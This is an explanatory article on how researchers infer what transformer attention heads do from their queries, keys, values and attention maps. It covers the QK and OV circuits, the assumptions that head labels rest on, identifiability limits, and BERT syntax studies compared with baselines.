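# Inferring what an attention head does from its queries, keys, values and attention maps

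## What queries, keys and values do, and how a head is read

An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's large language models. It moves information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. A transformer has many heads. BERT-Large, a language model that Google released in 2018, has 16 in each of its 24 layers, or 384 in all. For any given text, each head produces a table of numbers, called its attention map, which records how much each position draws on every other position. These maps are easy to draw and often look meaningful. For example, one head links every word to the word before it, and another seems to link pronouns to the people they refer to.

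Researchers have used drawings of attention maps as evidence of what heads do since transformers were introduced. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the architecture and suggested that it might also make models more interpretable. Its appendix shows several maps from a translation model. One caption describes two heads in the fifth of six layers as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a word such as "its" refers to. The evidence given is the picture, in which the attention from "its" is very sharp. Such a claim is a *reading* of a head. Someone inspects the head and concludes where it attends, why it attends there, what it moves, and what the rest of the model does with the result.

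### The residual stream

A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding a vector. The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a more probable token.

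The network has two kinds of layers. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately, and only attention layers carry information between positions.

So the vector at a position soon describes more than the token at that position. By the middle of the network, the stream at the word "sleep" may hold a lot of information about the subject of the sentence or about the previous sentence. Elhage and colleagues avoid the common name for these vectors, "embeddings", partly because they think some of the stream's capacity often goes to tokens other than the current one. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream until a later layer subtracts it.

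### From query and key to output

A head has four matrices, which training sets and which stay fixed afterwards. Write x_i for the residual stream at the current position i, and x_j for the stream at a position j from which the head might take information. The head then computes:

```
query     q_i  = W_Q x_i
key       k_j  = W_K x_j
value     v_j  = W_V x_j
score     s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d
weight    a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)
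output    o_i  = W_O Σ_j a_ij v_j
```

d is the number of entries in a query or key, and the dot in the fourth line is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The fifth line is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The sum over m runs over the positions the head can attend to. In a model that generates text, those are the current and earlier positions, because the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. BERT has no such mask, so its heads attend in both directions.

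The usual description, which is a good memory aid, is that the query represents what a position is looking for, the key what a position offers for matching, and the value what it passes on if the match succeeds. But the formulas contain only matrix products, so whether a particular query corresponds to anything a person could put into words has to be checked case by case.

Dividing by √d keeps the scores from getting too large. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of q and k were independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. With d = 64, the size they used, dot products would have a typical magnitude of about 8, and a softmax over scores that large gives nearly all the weight to the top position. They suspected that this hurts training by making the gradients extremely small. Dividing by 8 brings the typical magnitude back to about 1.

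Suppose a head operates on the text "Cats often sleep", with one token per word, and "sleep" is the current position. Queries and keys have four entries, so √d = 2, and values have two. The query at "sleep" is (1, 1, 1, 1). The keys are (1, 1, 1, 1) at "Cats", (1, 1, 0, 0) at "often" and (1, −1, 0, 0) at "sleep".

| Token | Query · key | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
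| Cats | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) | (0.67, 0) |
| often | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.24) |
| sleep | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which are the row for "sleep" in the attention map. Adding up the last column gives (0.76, 0.33). If the output matrix W_O copies these two numbers into the first two entries of the residual stream, the head's whole contribution at "sleep" is to add 0.76 to the first entry and 0.33 to the second.

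Small changes to this example show how the softmax behaves. Without the division by 2, the scores would be 4, 2 and 0 and the weights 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, a much sharper map from the same queries and keys. Scaled scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give exactly the weights in the table, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the scaled score of "sleep" rose from 0 to 3, the weight on "Cats" would fall from 0.67 to 0.24 even though its own score stayed the same, because each weight is a share of a total that includes the other tokens.

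The attention score is properly the number before the softmax, and the attention weight is the number after it, but some papers use "score" for both.

The heads in a layer run in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer's output as the heads' results concatenated and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products. We can therefore speak of "the output of a head", and later layers receive only the sum of these outputs.

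### Two circuits

Queries and keys affect the rest of the model only through their dot product, and values only through the output matrix. So the four matrices collapse into two products:

```
W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K        s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d
W_OV = W_O W_V         o_i  = Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j
```

The QK circuit, W_QK, takes the residual streams at two positions and returns a score. These scores determine where the head attends. The OV circuit, W_OV, takes the stream at an attended position and returns what the head writes when it attends there. Both matrices are large but low-rank. In the 2017 transformer, the residual stream had 512 entries and each head worked with 64, so each matrix is 512 by 512 but responds to at most 64 independent directions in its input, and the rest of the stream doesn't affect its output.

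The main lesson Elhage and colleagues draw from this rewriting is that where a head takes information from is separable from what information it takes. They imagine running a model once to record every attention map, then running it again with those maps held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from how the maps are computed. It also follows that the OV circuit never receives the query, so the query can change how much a head takes from a source but not what it takes. For example, if two later words attend to "Cats" with equal weight, the head writes the same vector from "Cats" to both.

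The algebra slightly simplifies real models. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that step into the neighbouring matrices, which leaves a scaling factor that varies by position. Many recent models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their position in the text. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) notes that scores in such models depend on positional information that is not in the residual stream, so no single W_QK covers every pair of positions.

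A *feature* is a direction in the residual stream that represents some property of the text, such as "this word is a plural noun". A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained model that splits an activation vector into a few active features from a very large set. *Ablation* means replacing a component's contribution with zero, an average, or its value on another input to see what changes.

### How a head gets its label

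Reading a head usually starts with plotting its attention maps for a few prompts. Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, describes BertViz, an open-source tool that draws a line from each token to the tokens it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. Given "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one head in the small version of GPT-2 attends from each word to the word before. Another spreads its attention about evenly over the earlier words, except the first. A second view shows all the maps as thumbnails, so that the reader can pick out heads by the shape of their patterns. For example, a cross-hatch marks a head in BERT that links words in one sentence of a pair to words in the other.

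Researchers then name the pattern. Vig, for example, shows heads in GPT-2 that seem to specialise in list items, verbs or acronyms. Vig also reports that these heads behaved similarly on other inputs, but gives no count.

The reader can then look at the queries and keys behind the attention weights to see which tokens match. BertViz also has a view that displays the query at a chosen token, the keys at all the others, and their entry-by-entry products, to show which entries raise the score. Vig used this view on a GPT-2 head whose attention decreases with distance, and concluded that the pattern depended little on the content of the text, because the queries were nearly identical at every token but the first. A small number of entries also seemed to produce most of the decrease.

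Conclusions based on the similarity between queries are more reliable than conclusions based on individual entries. Elhage and colleagues argue that the individual entries of queries and keys are not special, because nothing in the architecture ties a meaning to one entry rather than to a mixture of several. Applying the same rotation to every query and key in a GPT-2 head leaves all the dot products unchanged, so the model behaves identically, but different entries now appear to be responsible. The similarity between the queries also stays the same under any such rotation.

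A single prompt also shows only a little of what a head does. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects the queries and keys of one head over many inputs and plots them together in two or three dimensions. Queries should attend to the keys near them, so clusters in the plot suggest what the head matches on. This is only approximate, because the softmax depends on dot products, which track distance exactly only if all the vectors have the same length, and they don't. *AttentionViz* improves the fit by adding one fixed vector to all the keys, which moves them over the queries. This shifts every score for a given query by the same amount, so the attention weights after the softmax don't change. Reducing the vectors to two or three dimensions loses further detail.

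This procedure did not at first include what a head writes when it attends. BertViz did not display value vectors, and Vig listed them as future work. Yeh and colleagues likewise say their account covers the weighting between pairs but not the information that flows. Anyone using only these tools could see where a head attended but had to guess what it moved. Elhage and colleagues inspected the value path in two ways. They multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector at the attended position to map how large a vector comes from each position. They also passed a head's output through the unembedding to see which next tokens it made more likely.

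*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows the current state of the practice. It presents a tool that researchers at Anthropic built for heads in their own Claude Haiku 3.5 and in Google's Gemma 3. A user picks a head that is extreme on some metric and browses its maps over a large body of text, starting with the examples where it attends most strongly. The tool lists the tokens that most often attend and most often receive attention. It plots the head's queries, keys and outputs along their main axes of variation, so the user can see whether they form separate clusters. It can also break a score or an output down into contributions from features. Luger and colleagues state explicitly that the plots generate hypotheses and do not test them. One of the five machine-learning researchers whom Yeh and colleagues interviewed likewise valued visualisation as a way to arrive at hypotheses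 worth testing.

Finally, the researcher gives the head a label, such as "previous-token head", "coreference head" or "induction head". An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Others then use the label without showing the attention maps, and people who see it later tend to take it as a description of what the head does.

### Four claims in one label

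A label of this kind combines several claims that need different evidence, as one of Vig's examples shows. He gave GPT-2 two prompts that both begin "The doctor asked the nurse a question." One continues with "She" and the other with "He". The model's continuations implied that "She" was the nurse and "He" the doctor. Vig then found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse" while "He" attends more to "doctor". He wrote that the head appears to resolve coreference by the perceived gender of words and might be a source of bias in the model.

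*Where* the head attends is the part that the map shows directly, on these two prompts: from the pronoun to one of two nouns.

An explanation of why the head attends there is a claim about the QK circuit. Vig interprets the match as driven by gender. The pair of prompts gives this some support, since only the pronoun changed and the attention moved with it, so the query must depend on the pronoun. But besides the gender stereotype, "nurse" also differs from "doctor" in being the object of the sentence and the nearer of the two nouns. A head that attended from "She" to the nearer person and from "He" to the farther one would produce the same two attention maps. Swapping the two nouns in the prompt would distinguish these explanations.

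The OV circuit determines *what* the head moves, and attention maps contain no information about this. The head might copy to the pronoun's position the noun's identity, its gender, or only the fact that it refers to a person, or it might write almost nothing.

A claim about what a head is for is a claim about the rest of the network. Calling the head a source of bias means that later layers use its output and that the continuation depends on it. Vig presents this as a possibility, which is as much as the evidence allows. The head's attention map agrees with the model's output, but we would expect that whether the head caused the output or both followed from something earlier.

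A reader can be right about where a head attends but wrong about why, or can get both right and still misjudge whether the head matters.

### Six assumptions

Inferring what a head does from its attention map requires assumptions that people rarely state. Six of them matter most, and any one can be false even if the others are true.

*Position* is the assumption that what the model stores at a position concerns the token at that position. Suppose that in the sentence "The senator from Ohio resigned", an early head has copied information about "senator" into the stream at "Ohio", and a later head attends from "resigned" to "Ohio". On the map, the later head appears to connect verbs with places, but it is collecting information about the verb's subject. This is ordinary behaviour, because heads move information between positions. Chris Olah describes a simple case in an informal research note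 in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A head that attends to the previous token is thought to write a distinct feature meaning "the token before this one was X". Any later head that matches on that feature will attend to a token because of the token before it.

*Weight* is the assumption that a large attention weight means a large effect. It fails in the three-token example if the value at "Cats" shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.1, 0) and nothing else changes. "Cats" still receives 0.67 of the attention, and the map is identical, but its contribution now has a length of about 0.07, while "sleep", with a weight of 0.09, contributes a vector of length 0.13. Trained models can use this effect. When nothing in the text matches, a head may put its attention on a default position, often the first token, with a small value vector (an attention sink). Elhage and colleagues introduced value-weighted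 maps into the study of small models largely to keep attention sinks from misleading readers. These maps account for the length of the vector a head moves, but they don't show whether any later layer reads the direction it points in.

*Cause* is the assumption that the reader has named the property that produces the score. Someone might inspect a head on "Maria sings", "Peter runs" and a dozen similar sentences, see that it always attends from the verb to the name, and label it a "subject finder". In each sentence the attended word is the subject, but it is also a personal name, a capitalised word and the first word of the text. A head that responds to capital letters would produce the same maps, and the label would fail on "yesterday the dog barked at Peter", whose subject is lowercase.

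Attention scores are hard to interpret partly because a dot product returns a single number. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* that this number hides how the two tokens interacted to produce it, so two different matches can give the same score. Their method compares pairs that share a chosen property with pairs that do not, but the researcher still has to choose the property. In their toy experiments, the trained head did not always divide up the variables as expected. Where the researchers had built in one variable with several components, the head treated each component separately.

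*Unit* is the assumption that the head is the right thing to describe and that it has one job. Suppose a head attends from closing brackets to opening brackets in computer code, and from "grams" to the number before it in recipes. Someone who studies the head only on code would call it a bracket matcher, which is correct for code but misses what the head does in recipes. If a second head also matches brackets, removing the first might leave the model's handling of brackets intact. Engineers choose how to divide an attention layer into heads, and training need not divide tasks the same way. Since later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs, a task can easily be spread over several heads. Elhage and colleagues mention a milder form of this problem in one-layer models, where a head may show no weight for some pair of tokens because another head already attends to them and does the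 same work.

*Sample* is the assumption that the inspected prompts are representative of the text on which the head operates. A researcher might try a head on twenty short sentences about people, see it attend to the most recent name every time, and label it accordingly. If the model mostly processes web pages and source code, nearly all of that head's strong attention could fall on the indentation of program lines, and only rarely on names. Elhage and colleagues warn that patterns on one paragraph of a Harry Potter novel cannot give high confidence about a head's general behaviour, and they go on to test their hypothesis on repeated sequences of random tokens. Kamath and colleagues label heads in their diagrams by the role each plays on the prompt at hand, and say they do not expect that to be its only role elsewhere. Luger and colleagues, who looked at heads over a broad range of text,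 report that behaviour there rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

*Use* is the assumption that later layers do something with what the head writes. In the "Cats often sleep" example, suppose the head copies "plural" from "Cats" to the position of "sleep", and the next words are "in their baskets". Even if inspection confirms that the head wrote the feature there, the copy may not have contributed to the prediction of "their". Later layers might get the subject's number directly from "Cats" and never read the copy, or a later component might erase it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons erase information by reading it and writing its negative, to free the space. Inspecting the head can't show whether the model uses the copy. That requires removing or changing the head's output and checking whether "their" becomes less likely.

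## Mathematical limits on what an attention map can show

A wider sample of text can close some of these gaps, but others would remain even if a researcher recorded every query, key, value and weight of a head on every possible text, because different sets of numbers can produce exactly the same behaviour. A quantity is *identifiable* if a system's behaviour allows only one value for it. Several quantities that people read off attention heads are not identifiable, and the algebra shows which ones.

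### The coordinates of queries and keys

A head uses a query q and a key k only through their dot product. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace every query by Mᵀq and every key by M⁻¹k. The new score is

```
(Mᵀq) · (M⁻¹k) = qᵀ M M⁻¹ k = q · k
```

so every score on every text stays the same, and every attention weight with it. The result is still an ordinary head, with MᵀW_Q and M⁻¹W_K as its query and key matrices.

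Let q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), and let M have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The table shows what happens to the score under two changes of coordinates, one using M and the other a quarter turn of both vectors.

| | Query | Key | First product | Second product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | (3, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| After M | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After a quarter turn | (−2, 1) | (−1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |

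All three rows describe the same head, but someone who looks at the entry-by-entry products in BertViz would conclude from the first row that the first entry contributes most to the query-key dot product, and from the other two rows that the second entry does.

The quarter turn is a rotation, so it preserves lengths and angles, but M does not. M maps the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles, to (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The similarity between two queries therefore also depends on the choice of coordinates, as do the clusters in a joint plot of queries and keys. Identical queries stay identical under any M, so Vig's inference from nearly identical queries is fairly safe, although an M that stretched the small differences enough could separate those queries. Checking whether two queries give similar scores to the same set of keys produces the same result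 under any M.

In *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) calculates that if queries and keys have D entries, the choice of M gives D² free directions in the head's weights. The 2017 transformer has 64 entries per query and 512 in the residual stream, so the choice of M gives 4,096 free directions, one sixteenth of the 65,536 numbers in a head's query and key matrices.

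Training does not settle on one natural choice among the query and key matrices that give the same scores. Morrow shows that idealised gradient descent, with infinitely small steps, never changes the matrix W_Q W_Qᵀ − W_K W_Kᵀ, so the random starting weights set the balance between queries and keys. In experiments with nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, plain gradient descent kept this matrix nearly constant. AdamW, a widely used optimiser, did not, and its updates overlapped heavily with directions that have almost no effect on the scores. When Morrow reset each head's query and key matrices to a standard form every 200 steps, the overall loss did not change.

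Rotary position embeddings leave much less freedom to change coordinates. They rotate the entries of each query and key in pairs according to position, at a different rate for each pair. A change of coordinates preserves the scores only if it gives the same result whether it is applied before or after any of these rotations. Morrow finds that the only remaining changes are one rotation and one scaling per pair, with the inverse scaling applied to the key. M in the example no longer preserves the scores because it skews the two coordinates, but the quarter turn still does. In these models, a researcher can therefore meaningfully ask how much each pair contributes to a score, but not how much each entry within a pair does.

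Many recent models also make several heads share one key matrix, so those heads must share one change of coordinates. For a layer with the dimensions of Llama-2-70B, which has 64 heads in 8 key-sharing groups and 128 entries per query, Morrow's formulas give 1,024 free directions with both constraints and 1,048,576 with neither.

*Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves its output unchanged, but halves the gradient of the query weights and doubles that of the key weights. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore differ between two models that compute the same function.

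Values have the same freedom, and rotary embeddings do not restrict it, because they act only on queries and keys. Any invertible change to W_V leaves the head's output unchanged if the output matrix W_O undoes it. Suppose two tokens have the values (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the first entry of every value by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_O by 10 does not change the output, but the first value is now ten times as long as the second. A map that weights attention by the length of the value vector would therefore change. Measuring length after the output matrix, on W_OV x_j, avoids this problem, and W_OV x_j is the vector that reaches the residual stream. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing language models at lower numerical precision, uses this freedom to rotate value vectors into coordinates better suited to rounding. It does not rotate queries and keys, because rotary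 embeddings allow too few rotations there to help.

### Scores without their competitors

Even the score, which no choice of M can change, has no meaning by itself, because the softmax responds only to differences. In symbols, a constant c added to all the scores of one query cancels:

```
exp(s_ij + c) / Σ_m exp(s_im + c) = e^c exp(s_ij) / (e^c Σ_m exp(s_im)) = a_ij
```

A scaled score of 5 gives a token a weight of 0.99 if two competing tokens each score 0, one third if they each score 5, and 0.02 if they each score 8. A reader can recover the differences between a query's scores from an attention map, but not the scores' overall level. In the "Cats often sleep" example, the weights 0.67 and 0.24 have a ratio of about 2.7, whose natural logarithm is about 1, the difference between the two scores. The level can differ from one query to the next, so a higher raw score in one row of the table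 than in another doesn't mean a stronger match.

This has a consequence for bias terms, the trained constant vectors that many implementations add to queries, keys and values. With a key bias b_K, the score becomes

```
q_i · (W_K x_j + b_K) = q_i · W_K x_j + q_i · b_K
```

The last term doesn't depend on j, so it adds the same amount to every score of that query, and the softmax cancels it. Cordonnier and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, concluded that implementations can always leave out the key bias. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, confirmed this in experiments on understanding and generating language.

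A redundant bias can still mislead someone who inspects the keys. If b_K is (0, 10) and the query is (1, 2), every score rises by 20 and the second entry appears to dominate the match with every token, but the attention weights do not change. Any component shared by all the keys cancels in the same way.

The query bias adds b_Q · W_K x_j to the attention score. This term does not cancel in the softmax because it depends on the attended token, and it can make the head attend more to certain tokens whatever the current token is. The value bias adds the same vector, W_O b_V, to the head's output at every position, whatever the attention map, because the attention weights sum to 1.

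The cancellation of the key bias assumes that the model has no rotary embeddings. If the model adds the bias before rotating the key, the angle between q_i and the rotated bias varies with the distance between tokens i and j. The bias term then varies with j, and the head can use it to prefer particular distances.

### Different maps, same output

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose two tokens both have the value vector (1, 1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the output (1, 1), and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. The two maps differ in which token the head appears to draw on, but every later layer would receive the same input.

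With only two tokens, different attention weights can give the same output only if the two values are equal. If the second value were (2, 2), the value vectors would be linearly dependent, but the outputs would still differ, at (1.1, 1.1) and (1.9, 1.9). With three tokens, the values can all be different. For example, if the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

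*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that this happens in every head once the text is long enough. Suppose a query can attend to n positions and the values have d entries. A change in the attention weights does not affect the output if the changes, each multiplied by its value vector, add up to zero. The total weight stays at 1 if the changes add up to zero. These conditions give d + 1 linear equations in n unknowns, so they have non-zero solutions whenever n exceeds d + 1. Because the softmax gives every position a weight above zero, a small enough change makes no weight negative. BERT's values have 64 entries, so the result applies to any text of 66 tokens or more. At 512 tokens, a single query's weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output.

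Brunner and colleagues show how much this matters in practice by subtracting from each row of weights the part that has no effect on the head's output. They call the rest *effective attention*. On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw and effective attention in BERT were identical for short texts, and their correlation fell as the texts grew longer. Raw attention peaks in the middle layers on the separator token that BERT places between sentences, and in later layers on punctuation. Both peaks disappear in effective attention. However, effective weights can be negative and need not sum to 1, so they can't be read as shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant that removes the ambiguity and still produces a probability distribution.

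*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) criticizes the proof for treating the weights as free numbers, when a real head must compute them from queries and keys. With the keys fixed, the head can produce only the rows of weights that some query yields, and a query with 64 entries has far fewer degrees of freedom than a row of 512 weights. The head therefore cannot produce many of the alternative maps, and the paper finds that identifiability depends strongly on the size of the keys.

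The objection is right about which maps a head could have computed, but a large weight still doesn't imply a large effect. Although the model computes one definite map for each text, some of the attention in that map may make no difference to the output, and the map doesn't show which part. Experiments that altered attention weights in trained classifiers led to a separate dispute about whether alternative maps also discredit attention as an explanation of a model's predictions.

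### How much of a token remains at its position

An attention map shows attention between positions, and its edges are labeled with the input tokens at those positions. Brunner and colleagues measured how well those labels still describe the vectors in deeper layers. They ran 408 examples, averaging 58 tokens, through the 12-layer version of BERT. For each vector in each layer, they computed its sensitivity to a small change in each input token and expressed the results as shares that sum to 1.

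The median share contributed by a position's own token was 30.6 percent after the first layer, 14.4 percent after layer 6 and 10.7 percent after the last layer. In the first three layers a position's own token was always the largest contributor, but in the last two layers another token contributed more at 30 percent of positions. Most of the remaining contribution came from nearby words.

Even so, the original token's share of 10.7 percent is about six times the 1.7 percent it would get in an even split among 58 tokens. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the original token from the final vector, choosing among the tokens of the same text, and it succeeded for 93 percent of them. A late head that attends to "Ohio" is thus very probably attending to a vector from which "Ohio" could be recovered, but this doesn't show whether the head uses that part of the vector or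 some of the context mixed into it. The shares are also only a rough guide to content, because a gradient measures how a vector responds to tiny changes in a word, not the effect of replacing it.

### Nested brackets and the maps that solve them

The limits so far concern one head, with the rest of the model held fixed. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen and colleagues (2023) ask how much a map can vary when the rest of the model can vary too. They call methods "myopic" if they examine only individual components.

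Their test case is Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "([])" but not "([)]". A bounded Dyck language limits the nesting to a fixed depth. The model reads the beginning of a sequence and predicts the next bracket. After "([]", for example, it may open another bracket or close the round one, but not close a square one.

A programmer would match brackets with a stack, adding each opening bracket and removing it when its partner arrives. The bracket on top is the one that may close next. The natural guess is that a trained transformer does something similar, with each position attending to the bracket on top of the stack.

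Wen and colleagues work out which two-layer transformers predict optimally, assuming a minimal first layer whose output at a position reflects only the type and depth of the bracket there. Their condition, *perfect balance*, arises because inserting any number of complete pairs such as "[]" must not change which bracket may close next. The contributions that the second layer receives from an opening bracket and its partner must therefore cancel. If the opening bracket has the value v and receives twice as much weight as its partner, the partner's value must be −2v. Since values don't depend on the query, the ratio must then be two to one for every closing bracket that attends to the pair. For these models, the condition is necessary and sufficient for optimal prediction at any length. A second theorem gives an approximate version for models that predict nearly optimally on sequences of limited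 length.

Perfect balance restricts the ratio within each matching pair but not how a query divides its attention among pairs. The second layer's map can therefore be nearly arbitrary while the model still works. It can even put equal weight on every position so far. For example, suppose the value vectors have one entry for each combination of bracket type and depth. In "([]", the first bracket adds 1 to the entry for round brackets at depth 1, the second adds 1 to the entry for square brackets at depth 2, and the third subtracts 1 from that same entry. The average over the three positions is one third in the first entry and zero everywhere else, from which the next MLP can determine that only the round bracket is still open. The head keeps track of open brackets as a stack would, but its map shows no selectivity.

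*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a similar recipe for a single bracket type, in which uniform attention computes the balance of opening over closing brackets, and notes that trained transformers learn to simulate it. Wen and colleagues also prove a counterpart for weights, showing that a weight matrix studied in isolation can be a poor guide to what the whole model computes.

Training might in principle avoid such solutions, so Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on the task in the standard way. Typical second-layer maps did not match the stack pattern, and models that differed only in their random starting weights had very different maps. The average distance between two models' maps was 2.20 in one version of the experiment and 2.27 in another, compared with 2.85 for random maps. Maps from models trained on the same task were therefore only about a fifth closer to each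 other than random maps were. Some maps looked readable but suggested the wrong account of the model.

The differences between solutions sometimes affected performance. When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty that pushed attention towards balance, the models performed better on sequences longer than those in training. Evidently, unbalanced attention can be good enough for short sequences but fail on longer ones.

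How far this carries over to large language models is uncertain. The theorems prove that strange solutions exist, but not how often training finds them in a model with dozens of layers and varied text. They assume the minimal first layer, and balance is no longer sufficient for the standard GPT layer. Brackets are also a single task, whereas a head in a language model processes text ranging from recipes to source code. This variety may constrain its map more tightly than brackets do, but the map may be less constrained if several heads share one behaviour, as the attention superposition hypothesis holds. The argument also concerns only the study of single components, so it doesn't rule out explaining a model by studying its components together.

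Later work on small models suggests that this is sometimes possible. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates entire trained transformers into short programs in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. One of its models, with a single layer and a single head, learned a bracket language with nesting up to depth two. The program matched the model's outputs perfectly and showed that the head gave opening and closing brackets different weights rather than simply counting them. The paper connects this to the unbalanced attention in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

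Other trained models show the pattern that a programmer would expect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), each closing bracket attends almost entirely to the top of the stack, and blocking that one connection ruins the model's predictions. The residual stream also contained information about nesting depth, but the model's behaviour depended less on it. Wen and colleagues' theory also allows for stack-like solutions, so the two results are compatible. Together, they mean that a researcher can't tell from the task alone which kind of solution a given model has learned.

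*From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) arrived at an algorithm by starting from a transformer's attention maps. The transformer had learned the zeta map, a rule from combinatorics that turns one balanced sequence into another. The maps suggested that the model attends more to the steps at the highest level of the sequence and ignores all steps of one kind. The researchers tested the second observation by removing all attention to the apparently ignored steps, and they verified from the hidden states that the model computes each step's level.

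## Surveys of attention maps and the baselines they need

In 2019, several groups began to count how often BERT's heads behave in particular ways over hundreds or thousands of texts, instead of showing a few attention maps. Most of this work used the base version of BERT, which has 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers. A count is much less likely to be unrepresentative than one striking map. But anyone who compares 144 heads with a long list of hypotheses will find matches, and some of them will have trivial causes.

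### Heads that match grammar

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) compared heads' attention with linguists' grammatical annotations of sentences from the Wall Street Journal. The annotations link each word to the word it depends on, called its parent. In "ate the apple", the parent of "the" is "apple" and the parent of "apple" is "ate". The paper treated each head as a classifier that, given a word, picks the other word receiving the most attention from it, which requires no extra training.

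Some of BERT's heads did very well, though the model had learned from unlabelled text. One attended most to the correct verb for 86.8 percent of direct objects, and another to the correct noun for 94.3 percent of determiners such as "the". A third head linked mentions of a person or thing to an earlier mention of the same one with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for choosing the nearest mention with the same main word and 69 percent for a small rule-based system.

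No single head did well on grammar as a whole. The best one found the grammatical parent of 34.5 percent of words, compared with 26.3 percent for a rule that always picks the next word. Clark and colleagues then trained a small classifier on the maps of all 144 heads, along with standard word vectors, and it found the parent of 77 percent. A similar classifier with only the word vectors and the distances between words reached 58 percent, so the maps contain a lot of grammatical information spread over many heads. This doesn't show that BERT uses the information as the classifier does. Clark and colleagues say they wanted to know what the model had learned, and that finding a head that has learned a grammatical relation is important even if some tasks never use it.

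### Always attend one token back

These accuracies mean little without a baseline. Clark and colleagues also report a head that matches noun modifiers, such as "stock" in "stock market", to their parents 70.4 percent of the time. Always choosing the next word is correct 70.2 percent of the time. The head may be sensitive to noun modifiers, but its score is almost no evidence that it is.

Any head given a grammatical label may instead be attending at a fixed offset, always one token back or one token forward, whatever the words are. This is a strong alternative explanation because many grammatical relations hold mostly between neighbours, and BERT has heads that attend to neighbours. On Wikipedia text, Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did so for the next token. A researcher who looked only for grammar could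 easily give one of these heads a grammatical label.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) made this comparison central to *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*. They used BERT-Large, which has 384 heads, and added a second baseline, a copy of the model with random weights. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best head for each of five relations in both studies. Htut and colleagues used a different annotation scheme and ignored the direction of the links, so the fair comparison is between a head and the baselines for the same model.

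| Relation | Example (word → parent) | BERT-base, best of 144 | Fixed offset | BERT-Large, best of 384 | Fixed offset | Random weights, best of 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | the → apple | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | apple → ate | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Subject | dog → barked | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Adjective | red → apple | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
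| Adverb | quickly → ran | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 |

Accounting for the baseline changes how the heads rank. In BERT-Large, the best head for adjectives scores 84.0 percent and the best head for subjects 60.7, but the adjective head beats its fixed-offset baseline by about 5 points and the subject head by about 20. The result for direct objects is the most convincing, since both studies found a margin of about 46 points, using different models and different text.

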